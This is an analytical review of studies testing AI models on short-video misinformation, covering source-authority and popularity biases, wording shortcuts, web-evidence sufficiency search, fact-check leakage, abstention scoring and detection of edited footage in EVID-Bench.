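Huang and colleagues tested whether models, like viewers, trust a claim more when it comes from an account with authority. They gave the models each written claim with and without the account's name. Adding the name lowered the average belief score from 47.1 to 36.8 for false videos from verified organisations, which carry Douyin's red mark, and raised it slightly, from 72.0 to 73.0, for false videos from unverified accounts.

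The gap between these two groups was 36.2 points when the models saw the names and 24.9 points when they didn't, so something other than the names caused about two-thirds of it. The organisations' false claims were probably harder to recognise, perhaps because organisations make subtler mistakes than anonymous accounts do.

The paper doesn't give the number of false videos from organisations, but its scores are precise enough to calculate it from. Ratings are whole numbers, so an average over six videos can take only certain values, and all eight models' scores on organisations' false videos are among them. Repeating this for each kind of account gives the counts below, which add up to 100 false and 100 true videos and reproduce every model's overall score.

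| Account | False videos | True videos | Average score on false videos, names hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | 64 | 27 | 72.0 |
| Verified individual | 14 | 29 | 53.0 |
| Verified company | 16 | 26 | 61.5 |
| Verified organisation | 6 | 18 | 47.1 |

The headline result on authority therefore depends on six videos. For each model, the 10.3-point fall amounts to less than two steps on the seven-point scale in total across the six videos. A typical model could produce it by lowering its rating of two videos from 6 to 5 and leaving the other four unchanged.

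Trusting an organisation isn't necessarily a bias. In this dataset, 70% of the videos from unverified accounts are false, compared with 25% of those from organisations. Calling every unverified account's video false and every other video true would give the right answer 68.5% of the time. That pattern may partly come from how the researchers collected the videos, since they looked for the true ones among promotional and educational content. Still, it is reasonable to let the source influence a judgement when better information is lacking, but it is a fault to let a familiar name outweigh evidence against the claim.

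A second experiment gives stronger evidence that the names themselves matter. The researchers paired each claim with random account names, some from the false set and some from the true set. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL gave lower misinformation ratings to claims with names from the true set, whether the claim was true or false. Only the name changed, so differences between what organisations and other people claim can't explain the result. When asked directly, GPT-4o called 28.8% of the names from the true set reliable, but only 2.25% of those from the false set.

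Such an influence helps on true claims and hurts on false ones, so its overall effect depends on the mix of true and false claims. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) tests how models respond to the same dissent with and without a prestigious label, and tracks whether the extra answer changes fix errors or create them. Counting only how often a model follows the expert would treat both as the same bias.

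Other studies support the general finding. In *Who Endorsed It?* (2026), misleading endorsements from supposed experts made language models less accurate, including reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. When the researchers subtracted a pattern of internal activity that represented expertise, the models went back to relying on their own knowledge, so they evidently had that knowledge but had deferred to the endorsements. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o chose between pairs of answers with swapped source labels, and it showed the strongest preference for a source when one of the labels was "expert".

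Huang and colleagues gave their models the written claim and the account's name as text, but not the video or the red mark beside the name. On a real platform, the images can also contain signs of authority, such as a logo, a white coat or a wall of diplomas. *GradeTrap* (2026) found that authority cues in images shift models' judgements even when the models are told to ignore them, so a warning in the prompt may not be enough. Its questions were synthetic, however, and no subject experts had validated them. For a fact-checking pipeline, the simplest precaution is to hide the account's name from the model that reaches the verdict.

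### Popularity figures

Huang and colleagues also expected a herd effect, in which a model would trust a false video more if many people had watched and liked it. The ten most-liked false videos had a total of 10 million views, 550,000 likes, 373,000 shares and 50,000 comments. The researchers scaled these totals by powers of ten to make nine levels, from 100 to 10 billion views, and added them to the prompts for GPT-4o, o3 and the two Qwen models.

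Belief scores on the false videos instead rose with the popularity figures, so the models became better at rejecting misinformation when it seemed more popular. The paper's conclusion lists "significant Herd Effects" among its findings, which is misleading because a herd effect would have lowered the scores.

Huang and colleagues suggest that high figures made the models more confident in their first judgement. A simpler possibility is that the models treated huge numbers as suspicious, because people often complain about viral posts. The top level, 10 billion views, exceeds the number of people on Earth and might itself look fake.

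Testing true videos would have distinguished these explanations, because a model should endorse a popular true video more strongly if popularity raises its confidence, and less strongly if popularity makes it more inclined to call videos false. The researchers ran the popularity test only on false videos, so the higher scores might reflect a growing tendency to call everything misinformation. Such a tendency would be a serious problem for a platform, where many of the most-watched videos are accurate.

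### How wording gives away the answer

The wording of the written claims gives a clue to whether they are true, regardless of the evidence. Of the 100 false claims, 84 are affirmative, such as "PET bottles release plasticisers", while 62 of the 100 true claims are negative, in the style of "PET bottles do not release plasticisers". The sources probably explain the difference. The false claims came from rumours, which tend to assert that something is dangerous or remarkably effective, while the true ones came from a platform that exists to deny rumours.

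A program that called every affirmative claim false and every negative claim true would classify 146 of the 200 correctly, or 73%. If it gave only ratings of 7 and 1, its belief score would also be 73.0, higher than the models' average of 65.3 and the scores of five of the eight models. Writing such a program requires knowing which way the pattern runs. These models hadn't trained on the dataset, but a detector trained on it would quickly learn the pattern.

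The researchers noticed the imbalance and tried reversing every claim and its label. The false claim "PET bottles release plasticisers" became the true claim "PET bottles do not release plasticisers". This doesn't remove the clue, because the new claim is negative and true, which fits the same pattern. The reversed claims can still be classified with 73% accuracy from their wording alone. A better control would include equal numbers of affirmative true claims and negative false ones.

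The reversed claims help show whether the models relied on wording. The table gives average belief scores, with the number of claims in brackets.

| | Negative wording | Affirmative wording |
|---|---|---|
| True claims, original | 62.0 (62) | 55.0 (38) |
| True claims, after reversal | 58.0 (84) | 35.3 (16) |
| False claims, original | 50.8 (16) | 51.4 (84) |
| False claims, after reversal | 60.7 (38) | 58.7 (62) |

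Models accepted true claims more readily when the wording was negative, both before and after the reversal. On false claims, wording made almost no difference. The clue therefore seems to have helped the models, but much less than it would help the program. These averages may be unreliable, because the original scores in this test imply about 51 on false claims, while the main results give 66.2. Wording is also unlikely to explain the drop from bare claim to video, since almost all of that drop came from false videos.

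### What newer models might do

All eight models date from 2025 or earlier. The GPT-4o version is from November 2024, and Seed 1.6 Thinking, the newest with a stated release date, is from July 2025. Nobody appears to have repeated the test on newer models, so the scores are a poor guide to how well the models available to a platform at the end of 2026 would perform.

Newer models would probably do better. Gemini 3 Pro scored 68.8 on a Google DeepMind test of factual accuracy, compared with 62.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth*. The test covers models' internal knowledge and image understanding, which both matter for a video like the PET one. But it also covers web search and answering from supplied documents, which Huang and colleagues didn't test, and it isn't about deceptive videos.

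Researchers have since used newer models on health posts from TikTok. *RELIANCE* (2026) provides a dataset for testing whether models can identify inaccurate and harmful reproductive health information. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026) had three models label breast-cancer posts from screenshots. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on 96.4% of posts, with a kappa of 0.87, while GPT-5.4-nano agreed with each of them on 91.7%. Yet GPT-5.4-nano's labels had the highest kappa against human labels. Models, like human annotators, can agree closely and still be wrong, so a platform that combined several models' votes might gain less than it expected. Screenshots also leave out most of what makes plausible proof persuasive, such as the moment when the bottle shrivels.

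Rerunning the test on the same 200 videos would be useful, but the results would be hard to interpret. Huang and colleagues released their dataset in January 2026, so newer models may have trained on the videos' labels and the reasons behind them. A fairer test would use rumours that began after the models' training ended.

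## Tests that give models evidence from the web

The eight models in Huang and colleagues' test could use only the videos and what they had learned in training. A model that can search the web could look up the BfR's assessment of PTFE pans, or find that nobody has assessed a newer coating. But search results rarely answer a question directly, so the model also has to judge whether the pages it found settle the claim. Chen and colleagues built MiniVer-V to test that judgement on short videos.

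### What the model reads

Of the 195 claims in MiniVer-V, 97 have the verdict "supported", 39 "refuted" and 59 "insufficient". The videos come mostly from Douyin and Xiaohongshu, another Chinese social platform, and cover subjects such as international politics, health and natural disasters. Chen and colleagues split the material for each video into small units of evidence, 5,510 in total.

| Type of unit | What it contains | Average per video |
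|---|---|---|
| Frame description | An AI model's short description of one frame, sampled every five seconds, up to eight per video | 6.2 |
| Speech segment | A timed piece of the automatic transcript | 14.6 |
| Web result | The title, address and a snippet of a page | 7.5 |

The model therefore receives only text about the pictures. On a subset of 60 videos, it did no better when given the frames themselves. Every method in the test uses the same pool of units, so the scores measure how well a method selects and judges evidence, not how well it searches.

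### Relevant evidence and sufficient evidence

A unit is relevant if it bears on the claim. A set of units is sufficient if someone could reach a confident verdict from that set alone. Suppose the claim is that the pan in a video contains PFOA. An article on PFOA's health risks, the EU limit and the 2005 study of pan coatings are all relevant, but ten more pages like them wouldn't show what is in this pan, while one laboratory report on the pan might. A system that takes the five most relevant units can end up with five that make the same point.

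Chen and colleagues' method tries to build a small sufficient set, using a language model at each step:

1. The model rates every unit's relevance to the claim from 0 to 1.
2. The system puts up to ten of the highest-rated units in a candidate pool. At least two must come from the video and three from the web, because speech segments would otherwise crowd out the rest.
3. It adds the candidates to an empty set one at a time, most relevant first. After each addition, the model says whether the set is sufficient and how confident it is. The system stops adding when the model says yes with at least 80% confidence.
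4. It then tries removing each unit in turn, and discards any that the set can do without.
5. The model gives its verdict on what is left.

If the candidates run out before the set is sufficient, the system abstains by answering "insufficient" and skipping the last two steps. The search is greedy, meaning that the system always takes the next most relevant unit without looking ahead.

One claim was that a Sydney entrepreneur had halved his dog's tumour with a drug designed using ChatGPT and AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. From 74 units, the search selected a garbled piece of transcript and three web pages, and its answer, "supported", was correct.

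The greedy search did worse on a claim that a US company called "Newkins" screened embryos for more than 900 traits for $43,000. With all 32 units, the model identified the company as Nucleus Genomics and found that it screened for about 12 diseases and that the price was wrong. With the greedy search, the model had every unit that human annotators thought necessary, but its confidence stayed too low and it abstained. Adding units one by one works less well here than for a claim that a single page can settle, because refuting this claim requires comparing several partly conflicting pages.

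### How often the verdicts were right

Chen and colleagues measure performance with Macro-F1. For each verdict, F1 combines precision with recall, another name for the catch rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The greedy search returned "insufficient" 61 times and was right 23 times, a precision of 38%. There were 59 insufficient cases, so its recall was 39% and its F1 was 0.38. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the three verdicts. A program that called every claim "supported" would be right about half the time but have a Macro-F1 of only 0.22.

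Claude Sonnet 4 scored a Macro-F1 of 0.518 when it read all the evidence and 0.510 when it used the search, which kept only 4.5 units on average. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.08 in favour of all the evidence to 0.06 in favour of the search, so the sample is too small to show which is better. The two methods also made different mistakes.

| Correct verdict | Answers with all the evidence | Answers with the greedy search |
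|---|---|---|
| Supported (97) | 72 supported, 16 refuted, 9 insufficient | 66 supported, 8 refuted, 23 insufficient |
| Refuted (39) | 9 supported, 24 refuted, 6 insufficient | 7 supported, 17 refuted, 15 insufficient |
| Insufficient (59) | 33 supported, 11 refuted, 15 insufficient | 30 supported, 6 refuted, 23 insufficient |

A platform would care most about the "refuted" answers, since those could lead it to label or remove a video. The search produced 31 of them, of which 14 were wrong, including eight about claims that the evidence supported. With all the evidence, the model gave 51, of which 27 were wrong. Neither set of answers is accurate enough to act on without human review, and precision would be lower on videos with a smaller share of false claims.

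Letting the model choose its own evidence and reach a verdict in one pass was the worst method at recognising insufficient evidence. It gave a firm verdict on 56 of the 59 cases where the evidence was insufficient (95%). Its accuracy was still 57.4%, slightly higher than with all the evidence, because it did well on the "supported" claims that make up half the dataset. Its Macro-F1 was only 0.453.

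The abstention rule helped. Without it, the greedy search recognised 12 of the insufficient cases instead of 23, and its Macro-F1 was 0.469. But 22 of the 39 claims that triggered the rule had enough evidence for a verdict.

A much simpler rule did just as well. When the model read everything and the system changed any verdict with less than 80% confidence to "insufficient", Macro-F1 was 0.525. The search also takes more computation than one might expect from its 4.5 units. For the dog claim, it needed at least ten calls to the model (one to rate the units, four to add them, four to test removing them and one for the verdict), while reading everything needs one. Its advantage is that a person can inspect four units much faster than 74.

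Chen and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.5, which did better. Its Macro-F1 was 0.586 with all the evidence and 0.559 with the search, which kept 4.9 units on average. Using the search, it recognised 33 of the 59 cases with insufficient evidence and gave a firm verdict on the other 26. The open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.580 with all the evidence but 0.489 with the search. It judged evidence sufficient too readily, and kept only one unit for 60% of the claims. The method relies on the model's own judgement of whether the evidence is sufficient, with no outside check.

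### What the web adds to the video

When Chen and colleagues removed the web results and ran the greedy search without its abstention rule, macro-F1 fell from 0.469 to 0.273. The model rated 134 of the 195 claims consistent with their videos, but its verdict was "insufficient" for 153, because a match between a claim and its footage doesn't show that either is true.

Removing the frames and speech instead left Macro-F1 almost unchanged, at 0.484. This does not show that a platform can ignore the video, because a person had already watched each one and written down its claim, a task that was difficult for the models in Huang and colleagues' test. The annotators also wrote the claims from the footage, so the two usually matched and the video evidence could expose few contradictions.

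The web evidence was also limited. The model received at most the first 150 characters of each unit, which can hold several sentences of Chinese but only one or two of English. A snippet of the EU's PFOA regulation might include the clause allowing its use in making PTFE but cut off before the words that limit it to filter membranes and industrial parts. *VeriTaS* gives models more evidence. They can search up to five times per claim and receive the full text of the top three results where the software can retrieve it.

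A model may be unable to tell whether evidence doesn't exist or is only missing from the pages it can search. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) examined AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world text claims with web evidence. Of the 99 claims whose reference answers cited web pages, only 39 had every cited page in the collection that systems search. A system that abstained on one of the other 60 could lose marks even if it judged the available pages correctly. The "insufficient" labels in MiniVer-V have a related weakness, because an annotator with better search results might have reached a verdict.

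### How far the human comparison goes

Chen and colleagues also compared the units the search chose with those chosen by three annotators, who picked the smallest set they considered sufficient. The two sets were identical for 72% of the videos. On average, the search's set contained 97% of the units the annotators had chosen.

This support is weaker than it seems because the annotators, who were the researchers themselves, saw the correct verdict before choosing and so looked for evidence that fitted it. A checker has to recognise sufficient evidence without knowing the verdict. The task also makes little sense for the 59 insufficient claims, since by definition no set of units settles them, yet the annotators picked an average of 4.6 units for each.

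The sizes of the human sets are also odd. Fifteen contain exactly ten units, only two contain nine, and none contains more than ten. The search's candidate pool is limited to ten units, but Chen and colleagues mention no limit for the annotators, who had up to 91 units to choose from. The annotators may have seen the search's selection before making their own, in which case the overlap isn't an independent check.

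### When the search finds the fact-check

Half of Chen and colleagues' web searches included words such as "fact check", so the results could contain an article that had already judged the same claim. This was likely for some videos, because the researchers had found them through published fact-checks. They did not remove such articles or restrict the searches by date, and they acknowledge that this may explain part of the web evidence's value.

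Like scores based on the leaked evidence in MultiFC, scores obtained this way poorly predict how a system would handle a new claim.

The same doubt applies to *Pioneering Explainable Video Fact-Checking with a New Dataset* (Niu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which tested a system called 3MFact on 433 claims about videos, all taken from Snopes articles. The system turns the video into text and asks a language model whether it has enough information for a verdict. If the model is less than 93% confident, the system writes a question, answers it from the video or a Google search, and asks the model again. After at most three rounds, the model has to answer "true" or "false".

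3MFact was right 79.6% of the time with web search and 70.0% without it. Calling every claim false would have scored about 60%. The gain from searching is substantial, but Niu and colleagues don't mention excluding Snopes from the results, so some of it may come from reading the article that supplied the correct answer. The size of the gain is also uncertain because the published precision, recall and accuracy imply about 188 true claims in the run with search but 173 in the run without it, although both runs should have used the same claims.

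*A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) tries to keep fact-checkers' conclusions out of the evidence by removing results from more than 150 fact-checking sites and limiting the search to pages from before the claim. Blocking sites is simple, but a newspaper may repeat a fact-checker's conclusion. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested date limits on forecasting questions and found that both Google and DuckDuckGo still let through information from after the cut-off.

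Checking publication dates afterwards is difficult because many pages don't show them. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) looked at 5,565 pieces of evidence for text claims and found a trustworthy publication date for only 2,232. Of those, 419 (18.8%) were newer than the claim being checked.

Whether evidence that appears after a claim counts as a leak depends on the situation being tested. A platform deciding about a flood video within the hour can use only what exists by then, so a test of that situation needs a strict date limit. If the video returns a year later, the official flood report is legitimate evidence. *RAEGNet* (2026) keeps later factual reports but uses a language model to screen out pages that repeat a fact-check's conclusion. *CLEAR* (2026), a study of medical questions, distinguishes finding the test's own answer from finding the document behind it. Its web search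 found the original research abstract for 42.4% of the questions in one test. For the pan claim, the equivalent would be finding the BfR's assessment, which a good checker should do.

### Which sources deserve trust

A page can be relevant and free of leaks but still have no authority on the question. Chen and colleagues' search ranks units by relevance alone. In the dog case, its three web pages came from the Chinese edition of *MIT Technology Review*, a Chinese news site and Zhihu, a site where users answer each other's questions. Chen and colleagues describe the pages as independent confirmations, but the news site's confirmation came from the dog's owner, whose claim was being tested. If all three pages rely on his account, they amount to one source. A vet's measurements of the tumour would be much better evidence.

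3MFact does consider the source, but gives it little weight. It scores each search result on the quality of the website, how recent the page is and how relevant it is, then combines the three:

score = 0.25 × quality + 0.25 × recency + 0.5 × relevance

Suppose each part of the score runs from 0 to 1. A regulator's older assessment might get 1 for quality, 0.2 for recency and 0.8 for relevance, for a total of 0.70. A new blog post that repeats the claim word for word might get 0.2, 1 and 1, for a total of 0.80. The system keeps only the top three results, so a few such posts could push out the regulator's assessment.

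Giving quality more weight wouldn't fully solve this, because authority depends on the question, as the FDA page about grease-proof paper showed. *RAEGNet* is stricter and searches only a list of sources chosen in advance. Anyone can inspect such a list, but a narrow one will miss the specialist document needed to settle an unusual claim.

### Why some scores reward guessing

MiniVer-V gives credit for the answer "insufficient". Many tests don't, including the one in *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content*, which compares a web-searching system with other models on FakeSV and FakeTT. 3MFact can't abstain, and Niu and colleagues left out claims that Snopes had rated "unproven". They also counted claims rated "mixture" as false, so the partly true pan claim would probably be counted as false too.

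Suppose a model gives a verdict on a share c of the videos, is right on a share a of those, and abstains on the rest. Its measured accuracy over all the videos is a × c. If it guesses instead of abstaining and half the guesses are right, its accuracy rises to a × c + (1 − c)/2. For a model that gives verdicts on 60% of the videos and gets 90% of those right, guessing raises accuracy from 54% to 74%.

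| Out of 100 videos | Right | Wrong | No verdict | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains when unsure | 54 | 6 | 40 | 54% |
| Guesses when unsure | 74 | 26 | 0 | 74% |

The guessing model scores 20 points higher but gives more than four times as many wrong verdicts. One web-searching system in the comparison scored 33% on FakeSV, where tossing a coin would score about 50%. It probably abstained often, but the description of the scoring is inconsistent, since according to one sentence accuracy covers only definite answers.

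A fairer score would give one point for a right verdict, give none for abstaining and subtract k points for a wrong verdict. If a model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − k(1 − p) points on average, so it should answer only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). With k = 4, this threshold is 80%, the same confidence Chen and colleagues require before their search stops.

A confidence threshold works only if a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. In MiniVer-V, the search produced 134 firm verdicts, each based on evidence that Claude Sonnet 4 had rated sufficient with at least 80% confidence, but only 83 (62%) were right. A platform would have to measure the gap between confidence and accuracy on its own videos before choosing a threshold.

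### Explanations that contradict the verdict

In the system from *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content*, one language model looks for inconsistencies within the video. Another writes search queries, reads up to five snippets for each query, and assesses the video against them. The searches are limited to pages from before the video's fact-check, which should exclude the fact-check itself, although DuckDuckGo's date limits can let later pages through. A small trained model, the judge, then combines both analyses with the video's text and frames and gives the final verdict.

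The system was right on 85.6% of FakeSV videos and 86.6% of FakeTT videos. Without the web-searching model, its accuracy fell by about six points on each dataset, so the evidence seems to help. But the web-searching model's own verdicts were right on only 66% of FakeSV videos and 62% of FakeTT videos. Much of the remaining accuracy comes from the judge, which the researchers trained on each dataset partly to learn that dataset's biases. High scores on FakeSV and FakeTT are hard to trust because models can use these biases as shortcuts.

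The judge's role also undermines the explanations. The system explains each verdict by showing users the two language models' reasoning, but the judge can overrule both models. According to the published counts, it did so on 104 of the 542 FakeSV videos and 62 of the 299 FakeTT videos. In about one case in five, a user would therefore see a verdict alongside two arguments for the opposite verdict. The judge was usually right to overrule them (70 times on FakeSV and 51 on FakeTT). These corrections improve the score, but the verdicts come with no evidence that a reader could inspect, so they fail the basic requirement of evidence grounding.

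GPT-4o, acting as grader, rated the explanations on FakeTT 4.87 out of 5 for persuasiveness on average. The researchers acknowledge that these ratings don't measure whether an explanation reflects the judge's decision. A creator who appealed a "fake" label could receive two well-written arguments that the video was real.

The web-searching model also tends to treat a lack of search results as proof that a claim is false. It found no credible reports that an asteroid had just struck the Moon, and correctly called that video fake. The same reasoning led it to wrongly call a real video about a builder impaled by a steel rod fake. An asteroid strike would make news around the world, but a building-site accident might appear only in a local paper, in different words from the query. The right answer for the builder video was "insufficient", but the system can't give that answer.

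### When all the evidence comes from the video

The system in *Sparse Evidence Can Suffice* scores highest on these datasets without searching outside the video. The paper uses "evidence" to mean on-screen text, speech and frames. The system divides a video into up to ten segments and shows an AI agent a small thumbnail of each. The agent then chooses what to read in detail, such as the speech in one segment or the on-screen text in another. It can make up to 24 choices but usually stops after about eight. A second model reads what the agent collected, along with the post's description, and answers "Fake" or "Real".

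| System | Evidence | Possible verdicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, greedy search with Claude Sonnet 4 | Video and web | Supported, refuted, insufficient | 54.4% on MiniVer-V |
| Niu and colleagues | Video and web | True, false | 79.6% on Snopes claims |
| *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* | Video and web | Real, fake | 85.6% on FakeSV, 86.6% on FakeTT |
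| *Sparse Evidence Can Suffice* | Video only | Real, fake | 92.6% on FakeSV, 91.6% on FakeTT |

The results in this table can't be used to rank the systems. MiniVer-V is harder because it has a third verdict and includes the claims that other datasets leave out. The last two systems were also trained on FakeSV and FakeTT, so they could learn what fake videos in those collections look like.

Some videos contain evidence against their own claims. In the main example in *Sparse Evidence Can Suffice*, a video seems to show a woman breastfeeding a cat on a plane, but the scene was staged in a studio, according to on-screen text later in the video. An agent that finds this text has good reason to reject the claim. But a presenter who sincerely believes that his pan is poisonous won't include such a caption.

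The agent's training is also a concern. The agent learned by imitating examples from GPT-5.5, and the researchers told GPT-5.5 in advance whether each video was real or fake. They instructed it to look for something that disproved the claim if the video was fake, and to keep reading until the text, sound and pictures consistently supported the main event if it was real. The agent therefore learned to gather signs of consistency as evidence that a video is real, an inference that failed in MiniVer-V when the web results were missing.

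The system did worse on FakeVV, a dataset it hadn't trained on. Half of FakeVV's videos have their authentic titles, and the other half have titles with a changed name or other detail. The system's accuracy was 73.2%, where guessing would give 50%. It caught 80% of the altered titles but wrongly flagged about a third of the authentic ones. GPT-5.5, without special training, was right 67.8% of the time.

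*CEVA* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports the same limit in a different detector that uses only the video. The detector recognised a misleading post of the West Lake police drill because a few frames showed barriers and people filming at close range. It failed on a single-shot clip of an explosion whose description had been changed to name the wrong subject. Every frame showed an explosion, matching the title, and nothing in the frames could reveal the substitution.

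## Tests that search for the original footage

The best evidence against a video that supposedly shows an event is often other footage, because documents may not mention the clip. For example, a checker who found an earlier post of the explosion clip could compare the two descriptions and see which subject someone had changed.

The simplest case is real, unaltered footage with a false date, place or description. If a copy of a flood video was already online in 2021, it can't show a flood in 2026, even if the checker never learns who filmed it. But if the earliest copy the checker finds dates from the day of the claimed flood, the video could still be older, because an earlier copy may exist elsewhere.

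Edited footage is harder to check because the checker has to find the original and work out what changed. *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces EVID-Bench, a test of whether AI models can do both.

### The manipulated videos

EVID-Bench contains 222 manipulated videos made from public YouTube footage. The team altered 72 of them with AI tools. Nine professional editors recut the other 150, using a single source video for half of the videos and several sources for the rest.

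In one example, an editor rearranged real footage of a leather sofa being restored to make a bad review of a cleaning product with a false demonstration. The new version opens with the restored sofa, as if it had been in good condition from the start. It then shows old paint coming off during cleaning and ends with the damaged surface from before the restoration.

Each video's editor listed three to five false points in it, which the team then reviewed. A model gets credit for each point it identifies, and counts as fully explaining a video only if it identifies them all.

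### Choosing what to search for

The model receives 64 frames from the video, without sound but with any on-screen text. It then works in a loop:

1. **Hypothesis:** the model describes the people, places and events, looks for signs of editing or AI generation, and decides what to verify first.
2. **Search:** it writes one query of 5 to 12 words, and the system retrieves one YouTube video.
3. **Comparison:** it looks at 16 frames from each video to see whether they are related. If they are, it compares 64 frames from each and lists what is false.
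4. **Sufficiency check:** it decides whether the evidence explains the manipulation. If not, it writes another query, up to a limit of six searches.

Searching for a summary of what the video shows tends to retrieve the false story. For the sofa video, a search for "leather cleaner ruins sofa" might find complaints about cleaners or other copies of the edited video, which would seem to confirm the claim. The original is called "Leather Couch Cleaning and Restoration" because nothing in it was ruined. A better query uses only details that the editor probably didn't change, such as the type of sofa and the cleaning. The model is therefore instructed to search for names, places and events, and to leave out anything that appears synthetic.

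This requires guessing which parts are false before seeing any evidence, a circular problem similar to the one Glockner and colleagues described for written claims. A wrong guess can also persist. In one case, a model kept adding words to a query based on the video's title, although the relevant footage came from another source.

Searching with images avoids the problem of wording a query, but it found fewer originals. Yu and colleagues submitted 16 frames from each video to Google Lens, which found the original for 26% of videos, even with up to 160 links per video. GPT-5.5's written queries found it for 60%, with at most six videos retrieved. Google Lens can match a thumbnail or cover image, but search engines don't reliably index frames from the middle of a video.

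### What the models found

GPT-5.5 did best of the nine models tested. It identified 61.4% of the false points and fully explained 43.2% of the videos. The table shows its results by type of manipulation, with video counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Manipulation | What the editor did | False points found | Videos fully explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI generation** | | | |
| Identity swap | Replaced a person's face | 11.1% | 1 of 24 |
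| Synthetic insertion | Added an AI-generated segment | 16.7% | 2 of 24 |
| Object manipulation | Added, removed or replaced objects | 13.9% | 1 of 24 |
| **One source video** | | | |
| Selective omission | Cut footage that was essential to the meaning | 72.9% | 15 of 25 |
| Causal inversion | Reordered events to reverse cause and effect | 55.3% | 9 of 25 |
| Manipulative montage | Rearranged shots to create a false impression | 74.0% | 13 of 25 |
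| **Several source videos** | | | |
| Narrative fabrication | Joined unrelated clips into one story | 82.2% | 14 of 27 |
| Magnitude manipulation | Made a real event seem more or less serious | 98.9% | 20 of 23 |
| Contextual fabrication | Gave real footage a false time, place or attribution | 88.5% | 21 of 25 |

GPT-5.5 missed only one of the 92 false points about the scale of an event. These videos often show a recognisable event that a model can search for by name, with added footage from somewhere else. GPT-5.5 had more trouble with videos that had fewer searchable details. It fully explained only 3 of the 36 product, shop and restaurant reviews, which are more like the pan video than news events are.

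Models struggled to recognize AI alterations even when they had the original for comparison. In a home-repair tutorial, the team used AI to replace a broom on the wall with a large hammer and to change the tools in the presenter's hands. One model compared the two versions and called the altered one a faithful reproduction. When the team added whole AI-generated shots, such as an excited audience at a magic show, models tended to assume the shots came from another real video.

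GPT-5.5 wasn't the best at everything. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 30.6% of the false points in videos with swapped faces, compared with GPT-5.5's 11.1%.

Three researchers with video-editing experience, who could also search the web, examined 54 of the videos. They found 57.5% of the false points and fully explained 37.0% of the videos, slightly less than GPT-5.5 did on the full set. The researchers found more of the points on AI alterations (64.8%, against about 14% for GPT-5.5) but fewer on videos made from several sources (48.0%, against about 89%). The human sample is small, but the gaps are large enough to suggest that a person and a model might do better together. Yu and colleagues didn't test that combination.

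### Finding the original but misreading it

The most common failure in the search process came after the model had found the right video. In one case, an editor had recut a mostly positive review of a hydroponic growing system, which feeds plants a nutrient solution and has its own app, by moving later footage of healthy plants to the beginning. This made the solution and the app seem to ruin the plants. A Qwen3-VL model found the original with its first search, but it focused on differences in logos, the app's screen and the location, and concluded that someone had disguised the video's source. It then judged the evidence sufficient and stopped.

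The model treated finding the source as enough to understand the edit, but it also needed to compare the order in which the plants grew and withered, which no single frame shows. Yu and colleagues found the same weakness in other cases, where models described subtitles, brand names or technical specifications in detail but missed the false conclusion the edit led viewers to draw.

More searching can make results worse. In a first-aid training video with three swapped faces, a model limited to six searches identified all three swaps. With eight searches, it also retrieved an unrelated first-aid tutorial and treated differences between the two videos as signs of forgery. It then identified only one of the swaps.

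### How far to trust the scores

The way the videos were selected makes AI alterations look harder to detect than they generally would be. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro examined each candidate video without searching, and the team revised or discarded any video in which either model spotted an AI alteration. Recut videos qualified only if both models interpreted the story as the editor intended. The scores of 11% to 17% therefore apply to alterations that GPT-5.5 had already missed, whereas a platform would also receive many cruder ones. The filter may also have disadvantaged these two models relative to the other seven.

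In another respect, the test is easier than real checking, because the editors chose source videos that a search could retrieve, and most were still on YouTube. The original of a misleading clip might be on someone's phone, in a private group or on a platform that search engines don't cover. The main results are also probably a little optimistic, because they use the number of searches, number of frames and picture resolution that worked best on these same 222 videos.

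Because every video in the main test is manipulated, its scores don't measure false alarms. Yu and colleagues ran a smaller test on 60 authentic videos, but without GPT-5.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly reported manipulation in 10 of them (16.7%), while Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 3 each (5%). With only 60 videos, the true rate for either Claude model could plausibly be from 1% to 14%. All of the Claude models' false alarms came from the 20 videos of daily life and reviews, where the models may have mistaken ordinary cuts, which are common in short videos, for deception.

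Even a 5% false-alarm rate is high for a platform. At that rate, most of the example detector's flags were wrong when 1% of videos were false.

The scoring also doesn't show whether a model's explanations are based on evidence, because the three AI judges compared its list of false points with the editor's list without checking whether the retrieved footage supported it. People agreed with the judges on 94.5% of the points for GPT-5.5, so the matching seems reliable. But Qwen3-VL fully explained 33.3% of videos while finding the original for only 23%. Three other models also explained more videos than they found originals for. Some explanations may be based on other footage of the same event, which is legitimate evidence. Others may be good guesses from the edited video's own subtitles and joins, which would earn full marks without giving readers any evidence to check.

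### When there is no original to find

All the videos in EVID-Bench contain some real footage. A fully AI-generated video, like the one of Dr. Navarro and her honey advice, has no original, so a checker can't expose it by comparing two versions.

Failing to find the original footage is only modest evidence that a video is synthetic. Suppose a checker thinks a clip is equally likely to be old footage or fully AI-generated. If a search finds the original of old footage 60% of the time, as GPT-5.5's did, finding nothing raises the probability that the clip is synthetic from 50% to 71%. At Google Lens's rate of 26%, the probability rises only to about 57%. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the clip is genuine new footage that nobody has posted before.

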